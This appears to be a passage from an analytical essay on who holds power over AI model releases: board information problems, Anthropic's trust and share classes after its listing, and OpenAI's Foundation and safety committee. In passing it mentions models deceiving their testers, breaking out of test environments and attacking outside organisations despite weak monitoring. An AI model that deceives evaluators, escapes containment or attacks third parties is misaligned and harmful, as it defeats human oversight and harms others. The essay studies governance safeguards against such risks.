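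A footnote in Aghion and Tirole's article suggests how an uninformed board can use its authority. In the case they consider, one of the options the board might approve would cause it a loss. If the subordinate can supply evidence that the board can easily check, the board can refuse to approve anything until that evidence rules out the harmful option. If an AI company's board did this, the chief executive would have to show that a release is safe, and the safety lead wouldn't have to prove that it is dangerous.

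This works only if such evidence exists. A company can test whether a model completes a particular attack on a computer network, and outsiders can repeat the test. It is much harder to show that a very capable model isn't deceiving its testers, so on that question the board may have little more than the conflicting opinions of two people.

The model also leaves out honest mistakes. In it, anyone who investigates successfully learns the truth, so two informed people can disagree only because they want different things. A real board and its safety lead may want the same outcome but disagree about the facts, and the lead may be wrong.

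### Authority on loan

A board that knows its limits could promise to leave safety decisions to the lead. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, assumed that nobody can enforce such a promise, since the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. The arrangement lasts if it is a "relational contract", an informal agreement that each side keeps because it would lose more in future cooperation than it would gain now by breaking the agreement.

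Suppose a company's promise to respect its safety lead's veto is worth $30 million a year, because good researchers stay and report problems honestly. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the promise is worth $300 million today if the benefit lasts indefinitely. The company would give up a launch worth $100 million to preserve it, but not one worth $1 billion. An informal veto is therefore least reliable when the launch is most valuable. It is also weak when executives expect the company to run out of money soon, because they have little future cooperation to lose.

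Founders can make a veto more durable than Baker and colleagues assumed by writing it into the charter. If a safety lead's authority comes only from a policy the board can change, that authority depends on the board's reputation, which suffers only if other people find out that the board broke its promise. Aghion and Tirole suggested that a superior may build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. A safety lead would then be free to make small decisions but not to decide whether a dangerous model is released.

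### Who can recognise an expert

A board could try to solve the problem by appointing a safety lead it can trust. Yudkowsky doubted that most boards could pick the right person, and he called the difficulty "Graham's Design Paradox" after the programmer and investor Paul Graham. In *Great Hackers*, Graham (2004) asked how a company run by people with bad taste could hire a good designer. They couldn't judge a designer's portfolio, and he thought awards mostly followed fashion and connections. He said that managers who don't program likewise can't tell good programmers from bad ones.

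Yudkowsky applied this to alignment at two levels. People with only ordinary caution may not recognise someone who thinks more deeply about the dangers than they do. People with no sense of danger can't tell useful worry from executives' empty statements about safety, and they tend not to notice that they are missing anything. He therefore expected almost every new project to lack the right mindset, even if its founders meant well.

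In 2017 he thought that a project could succeed only by trusting him or his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, with a partial exception for Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher with a different approach. This solution doesn't escape the paradox, because a board that can't recognise expertise can't check his claim either. For anyone who insisted on trying without them, he recommended starting with a brilliant computer security researcher rather than a machine learning one.

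Graham's essay also contains a partial answer. He thought programmers can judge one another after working together on hard problems, though he admitted that when he first met Trevor Blackwell, whom he later considered a great programmer, he took him for "a complete idiot". A board could ask people who have worked closely with a candidate, but it would still need to know whose opinion to trust. Graham and Yudkowsky argued from experience and anecdote, and neither measured how often non-experts choose badly.

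Boards in other technical fields routinely rely on independent specialists, since few drug company directors could analyse a clinical trial and few airline directors could inspect an engine. This works well when the specialists have a record that outsiders can check, agree on the main tests, can see the relevant data and don't depend for their income on the manager whose work they judge. Frequent feedback helps most, because directors who don't understand turbines can still see when an engineer's engines keep failing and stop trusting that engineer.

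Some AI risks fit this description fairly well. If a safety lead predicts that a model will break out of its test environment and a rival predicts that it won't, the directors can see after the test who was right. They could ask both to write down their predictions before every major test, and keep score. The OpenAI employees who warned about weak monitoring did so before the company's models attacked outside organisations. That is a striking success, but a single success can be luck.

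Judging experts by their track records works least well for the danger that most concerns Yudkowsky, because nobody has yet aligned a system far more capable than humans. Experts also disagree, as his debate with Ngo showed, so a board can often find a respected one who supports what it already wants to do.

Secrecy makes independent advice harder to get. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that only a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether the most advanced systems are trustworthy, and that leaders would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak information. Its proposals include giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to internal models and publishing a safety case, a document in which the company argues that its system is acceptably safe. The essay concedes that the same small group would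 still make the decisions. The proposals conflict with Yudkowsky's demand for strict secrecy about research, although the company would keep the weights private.

### What reached OpenAI's board

Before a board can judge an objection, someone has to tell it there is a decision to make. Accounts by former OpenAI directors suggest that this didn't always happen. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, said on a TED podcast in May 2024 that nobody had told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." Transformer printed the transcript in *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*.

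ChatGPT soon changed OpenAI and the industry, but the company launched it as a free research preview, and its managers may have thought it too minor to bring to the directors. If so, the board's control over releases depended on what the managers considered important.

Toner also said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information on multiple occasions about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, and that the directors could therefore hardly know how well those processes worked or what needed to change. She described a chief executive as the board's "main source of information about the company" and said the four directors had stopped believing what Altman told them. According to Fortune (2024), she rejected speculation that a technological advance had frightened them.

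Bret Taylor, who chaired the board by then, replied that the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the events for a committee of the board. The review concluded that the earlier board had not acted out of concern about how safe or secure OpenAI's products were, how fast the company was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. Taylor added that more than 95 per cent of employees had asked for Altman's return.

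Taylor's reply contradicts Toner less directly than it seems to. Toner's main complaint was that the board couldn't trust its chief executive, and a board can lose trust without thinking that a particular product is unsafe. As Transformer pointed out, Taylor didn't address Toner's specific claims. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another of the four, wrote that OpenAI had not made the review available to employees, the press or the public, so outsiders couldn't check it. But Toner was a party to the dispute, and her account of what Altman told the board about safety rests largely on her own word.

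A test of GPT-4 in India raises a different problem, because a specialist review body already existed. According to Microsoft, it and OpenAI set up processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. The two companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or later deployment, and Microsoft said they had used the process for GPT-4.

In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the joint board's approval. The investigation drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to a summary by Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, OpenAI had advised against the test, and McCauley heard about it informally after a board meeting; Altman had not mentioned it. The summary also says that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership at the time, so Altman's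 silence may not have been deliberate. Semafor had reported in February 2023 that Microsoft didn't at first reveal that it had tested its chatbot in India. That report supports the claim that a test took place, but not the claim that it lacked approval.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors' E, the probability that they were informed, was close to zero in both cases. The model assumes that a proposal reaches the board, but these directors learned of a launch or a test after it had begun, when their right to refuse it was much less useful.

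### Ways to inform a board

The most obvious remedy is to appoint directors who understand the technology. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes this for a project run by the US government. The board would consist of technical experts, and Congress would give it binding authority over decisions such as whether to train a new model or give an existing one more permissions. A company could adopt a similar rule, but whoever appoints the directors must still recognise the right experts, so Graham's paradox applies to the appointments. A single expert on a mixed board can ask better questions than the other directors, but the others may then stop preparing and vote with the expert.

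A board can also hire its own staff to read test results and question researchers without going through the chief executive. The value of a body such as OpenAI's SSC depends partly on whether it has such staff. Embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a company) could give directors another account of the same tests if they report to the board as well as to management.

Direct reporting lines stop the chief executive from filtering what the safety lead tells the board. The lead could meet the directors regularly with no other executive present and have the right to put items on their agenda. Hastings-Woodhouse recommended that technical teams report at fixed intervals, whenever they increase a model's effective computing power (a measure that also accounts for better algorithms) by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on an agreed list. She wanted reports to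 start well before risk reached the level at which the project would have to pause, so that leaders would have time to think.

For emergencies, she pointed to CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. This is good evidence that a dedicated channel can deliver warnings faster, but it doesn't show that the officials who received them made better decisions.

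People also have to be willing to use the channel. Toner said that in October 2023 two OpenAI executives told the board about their experiences with Altman, which they had not felt comfortable doing before. They sent screenshots and other documents, and the directors took them seriously. She also said that employees feared retaliation and that the executives later tried to play down what they had told the board. The directors evidently learned things directly from the executives that they had not learned from Altman, but they learned them late and couldn't count on the executives to repeat them in public.

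Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposed a protected dissent channel in which a surrogate argues the case, so that the person who raised the concern can remain anonymous. The process would have to resolve the disagreement rather than just record it. Anonymity may be hard to preserve, since only a few people may know a given test result. She based her proposals on interviews with experts and on precedents from government, and nobody has yet shown that the proposals improve decisions about AI.

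Better information may also lead a board to overrule its safety lead more often. If new staff raise E from 0.2 to 0.6 in the earlier example and nothing else changes, the probability of an override rises from 8 to 24 per cent. A board that cares about safety but doesn't understand how hard alignment is would probably use the information well, and some of its overrides would correct the lead's mistakes. But a board that wants to publish the system already disagrees with the lead about what to do, and it needs the lead's approval less once it understands the technology.

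## Anthropic's trust and special shares: who chooses the directors

At most companies, stockholders elect the directors. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of them, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, it also gave its seven founders a bare majority of the votes on nearly everything else that stockholders decide.

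### How the trust came to elect directors

Anthropic's first investment documents, from 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, the company had lawyers look for weaknesses in the plan. When its Series C funding round closed in 2023, it amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust can hold and which lets the trust elect and remove some of the directors. The number of these directors was to rise as the company passed certain dates and funding milestones, and Anthropic promised the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years.

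Anthropic thought that being a public benefit corporation was not enough, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, so directors still have more reason to please stockholders than the public. The trust is a stockholder with almost no money at stake. Anthropic expected the trust to stay out of ordinary business and to matter in extreme cases, for example by ensuring that managers have a reason to check a future model for catastrophic risks before racing to release it.

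The trust is legally a purpose trust, meaning it serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Its purpose is the same as Anthropic's, and the trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company responsibly balances its mission, the people it affects and its stockholders' financial interests. The trustees therefore have no instruction to put safety above everything else.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. One was Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whom Yudkowsky had doubted less than he doubted everyone else. Another was Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. Trustees can't profit from a launch, but one who wants another term might hesitate to antagonise the colleagues who vote on it.

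### A majority for 38 days

The trust had chosen a majority of the board, four of the seven directors, once it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on 14 April 2026. Its other three choices were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House; and Jay Kreps, a software executive.

Kreps resigned on 22 May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's reading of the company's certificate of incorporation, reports that his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other stockholders: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors elected. Under the certificate in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no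 conflict of interest. Dario Amodei could therefore have overruled all the trust's directors in a three-to-three vote on a launch.

There is no public sign that the board ever split this way, and the trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat. But the trustees took more than four months to do so, which made their right to elect four directors weaker in practice than it appears.

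### What the trustees do not decide

In the filing for its listing, Anthropic stated that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They also don't approve individual models. The company makes those decisions under its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, although the directors they elect can.

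A safety lead who loses an argument with management therefore can't ask the trustees for a ruling. The trustees could advise the board to listen, or they could replace directors who wouldn't. Replacing directors would probably take longer than a launch, unless the trustees already had candidates ready.

The trustees have a right to advance notice of certain actions. loops gives two examples, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Notice that the company planned to hand a model's weights to someone else might matter a great deal, but the trustees would still have to persuade or replace the directors in time to stop the transfer. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, whereas NDTV Profit and Popular AI describe only a power over who sits on the board.

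### The shares after the listing

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company must submit before selling shares to the public. Its shares began trading on 19 November. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company and some existing holders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion, the largest initial offering on record.

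The filing divides the common stock into five classes, which Financial Express set out from an amended version.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other ordinary investors | One per share | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven founders | 50.1% on general stockholder matters | None |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
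| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Class F and Class T each consist of a single share. The Class F share carries 50.1 per cent of the total vote, so its number of votes rises if Anthropic issues more Class A stock. If the other shares have 10 billion votes between them, it has about 10.04 billion. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the founders' combined ownership at about 10 per cent of the company. They could sell most of that and still control the general vote. Their own Class A shares give them further votes, and Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

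No founder controls the Class F share alone. Each of the seven has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides, so any four are enough, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, though some decisions need more. If the founders can't form a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, subject to a quorum. If six founders split three to three, the public investors would therefore decide.

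The Class F share elects the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. It has no say over the trust's four.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members at the time of the filing were Narasimhan and Liddell, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Reuters did not report whether the committee can stop a release or only advise the other directors. Both men have run or helped run very large organisations, but neither is an alignment researcher, so they depend on Anthropic's staff or outside experts to interpret test results.

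Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee board nominations. Anthropic is exempt because the trust elects a majority of its directors, which makes it a "controlled company" under the exchange's rules. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a senior manager, on the nominating committee. This gave her a formal part in choosing board candidates, although the trust's power is supposed to keep the board independent of management.

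### When the founders leave

The founders' majority can survive the departure of most founders, but it can also end. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the final prospectus sets out a further period of 450 days that begins if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. At the end of that period, about a year and a half after the number fell below three, the company takes back the Class F share without paying for it. If exactly three founders remain, the process doesn't start, and control may rest with two people, since two of the three are a majority.

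Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The board then divides into three classes with staggered three-year terms. A hostile buyer of Anthropic's shares would have to wait for directors' terms to end, and it still couldn't elect a majority as long as Class T remained in place.

The company also planned for the possibility that someone not bound by the mission would acquire the Class T stock. Reuters reported that the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This protection is weak because such provisions leave a board a lot of freedom.

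### If the trustees want a director out

Suppose the trustees conclude that a director approves launches too readily, but the founders want to keep that director. If the director holds one of the trust's four seats, the trustees can remove them and elect someone else. The founders have no vote, so they cannot block the replacement. They can argue with the trustees and, through the company, give their views when the trustees next choose a new trustee.

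If the director holds one of the other three seats, four founders can re-elect the director through the Class F share, and the trust has no vote.

The trust can't remove Dario Amodei from the board, but the four directors it elected can outvote the other three and dismiss him as chief executive. He would stay on the board for as long as the founders kept electing him. The trustees would need to have chosen directors willing to dismiss him, because directors owe a duty to the company and don't have to follow the trustees' instructions. If one of the four seats were empty, the vote would tie at three to three. Under the pre-listing rule, Amodei's conflict of interest would stop him from breaking the tie, but a tied motion fails, so he would keep his job.

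The trust has real power over Anthropic's leaders, but it exercises that power through two groups of people, either of which may decide not to act.

### If public shareholders oppose a delay

If the board delayed a model for six months because the safety lead wasn't satisfied, holders of Class A stock couldn't overrule it, even if they all objected. Together they have 49.9 per cent of the general vote, some of which belongs to the founders. They can't replace the trust's four directors, and they can't replace the other three as long as four founders vote together. Even a majority of the votes wouldn't let them order a launch, because the board makes that decision. Protos quotes a warning in the prospectus that Class A buyers cannot change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

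Shareholders could sue the directors for failing to balance the required interests. Now that Anthropic is listed, they need only hold $2 million in shares to sue, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. But a board that had considered the test results and the cost of waiting would probably win, especially since Anthropic had warned investors that its public benefit purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

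The board could still face financial pressure. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Several large suppliers, including Nvidia, Broadcom and Google's parent company, also bought shares in a $26 billion private placement. These suppliers can make a delay expensive even without votes, and they are the "superstakeholders" whose influence such structures had neglected, according to the Harvard Law Review chapter.

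The company can afford one delay, though. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the offering and placement brought in roughly $105 billion more. This would cover the coming year's commitments more than three times over, before counting any revenue. A delay of several years would be harder to afford.

On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The share structure gives him and his co-founders unusual freedom to keep that promise, but doesn't oblige them to. Shareholders would have equally little power whether they wanted a longer delay than the board did or no delay at all.

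### If founders and employees want to change the trust

Most changes to Anthropic's trust need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. But Anthropic set up the trust so that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change it and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company called this a "failsafe" in case it had not got the experiment right the first time. The required supermajority grows as the trust gains power, because the company would by then have more experience and the stakes would be higher. Anthropic's 2023 announcement did not give the percentages.

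The new share classes make it unclear who could now assemble that supermajority. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). He may be right, but neither his summary nor the press accounts of the share classes give vote counts, so his claim should count as unconfirmed until someone quotes the exact votes required.

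They do not appear able to use the ordinary route of amending the charter. The board would have to propose the amendment, and the trust elects most of the board. Section 242(b)(2) of the Delaware Code also gives a class of shares its own vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights. Only the trust holds Class T, so it could block such an amendment. The certificate that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 also allowed Class T to become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. loops concluded that any means of dismantling the trust without its consent must be in the trust's own agreement.

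Mowshowitz's reading therefore depends on how the failsafe counts votes, which it could do in at least two ways. It could count them as in a general stockholder vote, where the founders would start with 50.1 per cent. If the threshold were, for example, 75 per cent, they would need another 24.9 percentage points, or about half of the Class A votes. At 85 per cent, they would need about 70 per cent of the Class A votes. Employees might supply some of these, but the founders would probably need outside investors too. The founders had no Class F share before the listing, so counting it would make the trust easier to overrule than it used to be.

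Alternatively, the failsafe could require the founders' class and the employees' class to approve separately. This would fit Mowshowitz's description well, since Class E votes only on specified matters. It would also let employees protect the trust by blocking changes the founders wanted.

It isn't obvious which side a safety-minded person should want to win. Employees own shares and gain from a higher price, but Mills' reporting suggested that some of them are more worried about Anthropic's models than its executives are. If the trustees failed to understand a danger that the researchers saw, an employee vote could usefully correct them. But if researchers and trustees both wanted to stop a profitable launch, the rest of the staff could use the same vote to remove the obstacle.

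Fried and Reiter, who objected to self-appointed guardians, think the failsafe makes Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's because it lets a supermajority of investors end the trust (Fortune, 2026). Fortune wrote about their paper before the S-1 became public. Critics on the safety side object to the same provision.

### Secrecy, vacancies and expertise

One of the earliest objections was that outsiders could not tell how strong the trust was. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that if stockholders can override the trust on undisclosed terms, its right to elect directors may be worth little. It also asks what it means that the company and certain long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust agreement. This arrangement is probably innocent, because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to take its trustees to court, so someone else must be able to. The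 power to enforce the agreement matters only if the trustees break the trust's rules.

The larger complaint, which was harder to answer, was about disclosure. On 7 October 2026, neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement that seems to bind the trust was public, so outsiders could not tell whether the voting agreement restricted whom the trust can appoint. loops asked Anthropic to publish both and thought it might do so as part of the listing.

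Investors now know from the registration statement that the trust elects four of the seven directors, that the founders elect the other three, and roughly how both arrangements can end. Anthropic has also said that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders. Public accounts of the filing still omit the votes needed to override the trustees, the detail that matters most to anyone relying on the trust in a crisis.

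The trust has been slow to fill seats since long before Kreps left. Matheny stepped down as a trustee in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and critics complained later that year that the trust had replaced neither. Finding people with the right experience and no conflicts of interest can reasonably take months, but the trust could keep a list of vetted candidates. It has little excuse for long gaps when its main job is to fill four board seats and five seats of its own.

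Christiano's departure also removed the trustee who knew the most about alignment. Later appointees included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar and former judge, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz described the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Anthropic argues that such trustees are useful because AI affects governments, institutions and the economy as well as computer systems. It praised Cuéllar's background in law, governance and international affairs at a time when governments are adopting AI quickly.

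That is a fair reason to want Cuéllar, and a trustee who only picks directors may need judgement about people more than technical skill. But Graham's paradox still applies one level up, because trustees who can't evaluate alignment work must choose the directors who will judge the safety lead. None of the trust's three known directors in October had made a career of studying alignment.

### What foundation-owned companies suggest

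Anthropic told investors that its structure had no direct precedent among public companies, according to a CNBC report cited in UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. But *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also traces parts of it to the New York Times, where a family trust controls the shares that elect most of the directors. The best statistical evidence on similar structures comes from Denmark, where nonprofit foundations control several of the largest companies, including Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Maersk.

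Economists once expected foundation-owned companies to do badly, because nobody with a personal stake watches the managers. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that foundation-owned companies listed in Copenhagen performed no worse than others listed there. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies tend to survive longer, borrow less and change their managers less often.

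*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) compares the foundations and finds that companies did better when the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's managers, for instance by sharing fewer members with the company's board. If this carries over to Anthropic, its trustees should be wary of how much they consult the company about new trustees.

All these studies measured business results, so they can't show whether a foundation would give up a very profitable product because it might be dangerous, which is what Anthropic's trust is for. Danish founders also tended to give companies to foundations after the companies had already succeeded, which may explain part of the foundations' good record.

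A Danish foundation usually holds a large economic stake in its company and relies on the dividends for income, so it has a strong reason to watch the company closely. Anthropic's trustees lack that financial incentive. A public authority also supervises Danish foundations and must approve important changes to their charters, whereas a large enough group of Anthropic's stockholders can change the trust.

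Novo Nordisk is a recent example of how a controlling foundation can change a company's board. Its foundation holds about 28 per cent of the capital and 77 per cent of the votes. In October 2025 the foundation disagreed with the company's chair about how quickly to renew the board. He and the six other independent directors stepped down, and the foundation's chair took his place. The foundation acted because it thought the board had been too slow to respond to changes in the American market for obesity drugs.

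## OpenAI's nonprofit board and its power to stop a release

OpenAI, like Novo Nordisk, has a foundation that controls its board. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company, and a committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model. Anthropic's trustees have neither power. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so the people who hold this veto are mostly the company's own directors.

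### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and from 2019 it raised money through a commercial subsidiary that the nonprofit managed. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and end the nonprofit's control over it. Under this plan, the nonprofit would have spent its money on health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, investigated the plan and pressed OpenAI to change it. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

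The two officials then agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for a list of commitments. OpenAI and the California Attorney General's Office (2025) recorded California's version in a memorandum dated 27 October 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice published its main terms, which closely match California's, the next day in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

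The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is called OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation holds the PBC's Class N common stock, a special share class. As long as the Foundation holds this stock, only its board can appoint the PBC's directors, and the board can also remove them. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission or governance guidelines, sell itself or its material assets, or issue more Class N stock. It also needs written approval for most new shares that would vote on directors and for charter changes that would specifically harm Class N stock. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock.

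Other stockholders have some power over the directors too. According to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the original plan, a two-thirds vote of the PBC's stockholders can remove a director. The other stockholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, or three people on a nine-member board. They could remove a director for holding back a lucrative model, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

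The other shareholders would need to be nearly unanimous to reach two-thirds without the Foundation, though. The Foundation owned about 26 per cent of the common equity after the restructuring, so if every share has one vote, two-thirds of the total is about 90 per cent of the remaining votes.

The Foundation, whose stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, also received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would bring it to about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. Not For Private Gain objected that the warrant rewards speed and could bias decisions about releases. The money would go to charity, not to the directors, but a director who wants to fund medical research could sincerely see a long delay as a loss to the public.

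### What the directors may consider

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) usually balance stockholders' financial interests with the public benefit. When a decision concerns safety or security, however, OpenAI's charter requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, and they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

The directors of the imaginary company whose model helped with a network attack in 3 of 100 test runs could lawfully refuse a six-month delay on the grounds that investors would lose revenue. OpenAI's directors could not give that reason. They might still argue that the revenue would pay for safety research, because that argument is based on the mission.

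OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Delaware described the mission in its announcement as including the "safe development and distribution" of the technology. But the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune (2026) that neither the Foundation's mission nor the PBC's explicitly mentions safety, which will make it hard to hold the boards accountable for it. A director who only has to consider what benefits humanity can weigh the patients and scientists a new model would help against the people it might harm.

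OpenAI's leaders also tend to see wide access as a form of safety. Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). They were defending broad access to AI, which is possible without publishing weights. A director who shares their view could vote for a risky launch without considering profit. The clause therefore restrains a board that knows a model is dangerous and wants the revenue, but it does little to restrain the board in Yudkowsky's first case, which doesn't understand how hard alignment is.

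The memorandum also requires the PBC to publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the company's legal charter. In the Charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. Not For Private Gain welcomed the promise but pointed out that it would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate of incorporation.

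### What the committee can order

The Safety and Security Committee had much less power when OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024. Its job was to make recommendations to the full board. Its members were four directors, including Altman, and five of the company's technical and policy experts. Altman left the committee later that year. On 15 September 2024 the nonprofit's board set out the committee's current authority in a written consent that OpenAI has not published.

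The memorandum quotes part of that document. The committee oversees and reviews safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". The PBC and the nonprofit must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions relating to safety and security. The committee can require mitigation measures, up to halting a release, even if the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, would permit it.

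Only part of the process that brings a model to the committee is public. Company staff test the model and assess the results under the framework. The committee then conducts what its chair, Zico Kolter, has called a "final review", and it can ask for more data first. It can allow the release, delay it or require stronger safeguards. It has the final decision on new models such as GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

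Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies AI safety. As chair, he must sit on the nonprofit's board and may not be a PBC director. He has no vote on the PBC's board, but he can attend all its meetings and those of its committees. He also receives all the information the PBC's directors regularly get, and anything else they are given on safety and security. These rights stop the company from telling its own board something and keeping it from the committee. They would not have helped in 2022, when, by Toner's account, managers launched ChatGPT without telling the board.

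### Who can change the committee

Suppose the committee orders a two-month delay and the company wants to launch next week. The PBC's board can't lawfully approve the launch by itself, because the contract gives the committee that decision. But the Foundation's board could look for more agreeable committee members.

The memorandum protects the committee's authority better than it protects its members' seats. It gives no member a fixed term, sets no technical qualifications and does not limit when the board may replace someone. A Delaware board ordinarily chooses the members of its committees, so unless the unpublished documents provide otherwise, six of the eleven directors could replace most of the committee. They would still need a chair who isn't on the PBC's board, and in late 2026 only two directors qualified.

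| Change | Who decides | Notice the memorandum requires |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the SSC | Probably the Foundation's board | None |
| Authority of the SSC | Foundation's board | Advance notice if the change is material |
| Appointment of PBC directors | Foundation's board | None |
| Removal of PBC directors | Foundation's board, or two-thirds of stockholders within the yearly limit | None |
| The PBC's mission or the Class N rights | The PBC, with the Foundation's approval | 21 days before the Foundation consents |

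Directors who replaced the committee to get one model released would take a legal risk, because they owe their duties to the mission and either attorney general could ask them to explain the decision. There is no public sign that anyone has tried this. Still, a safety lead who relies on the committee also depends on the full Foundation board not to interfere with it.

### The same people on both boards

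In November 2025 the committee had four members. Kolter was the only one who didn't also sit on the company's board (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). One of the others was Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. Another member joined in September 2026, so if nobody has left since, the committee has five members, three of whom serve on both boards.

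A director who sits on both the nonprofit and PBC boards might approve a PBC revenue plan that depends on a June launch, then decide two days later, as a nonprofit director, whether the launch is safe. The law reduces this conflict by requiring the director to disregard profit on safety questions in both roles, but the director may still be reluctant to tell colleagues that the revenue plan has to change. The memorandum's remedy is annual training by the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers on the duties owed to each board.

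Not For Private Gain argued that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the PBC, the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss them is "effectively meaningless". The argument is persuasive for appointments, because the shared directors would be judging their own performance. It is less persuasive for releases, because the committee has a separate legal power over them and Kolter has no seat on the company's board to lose.

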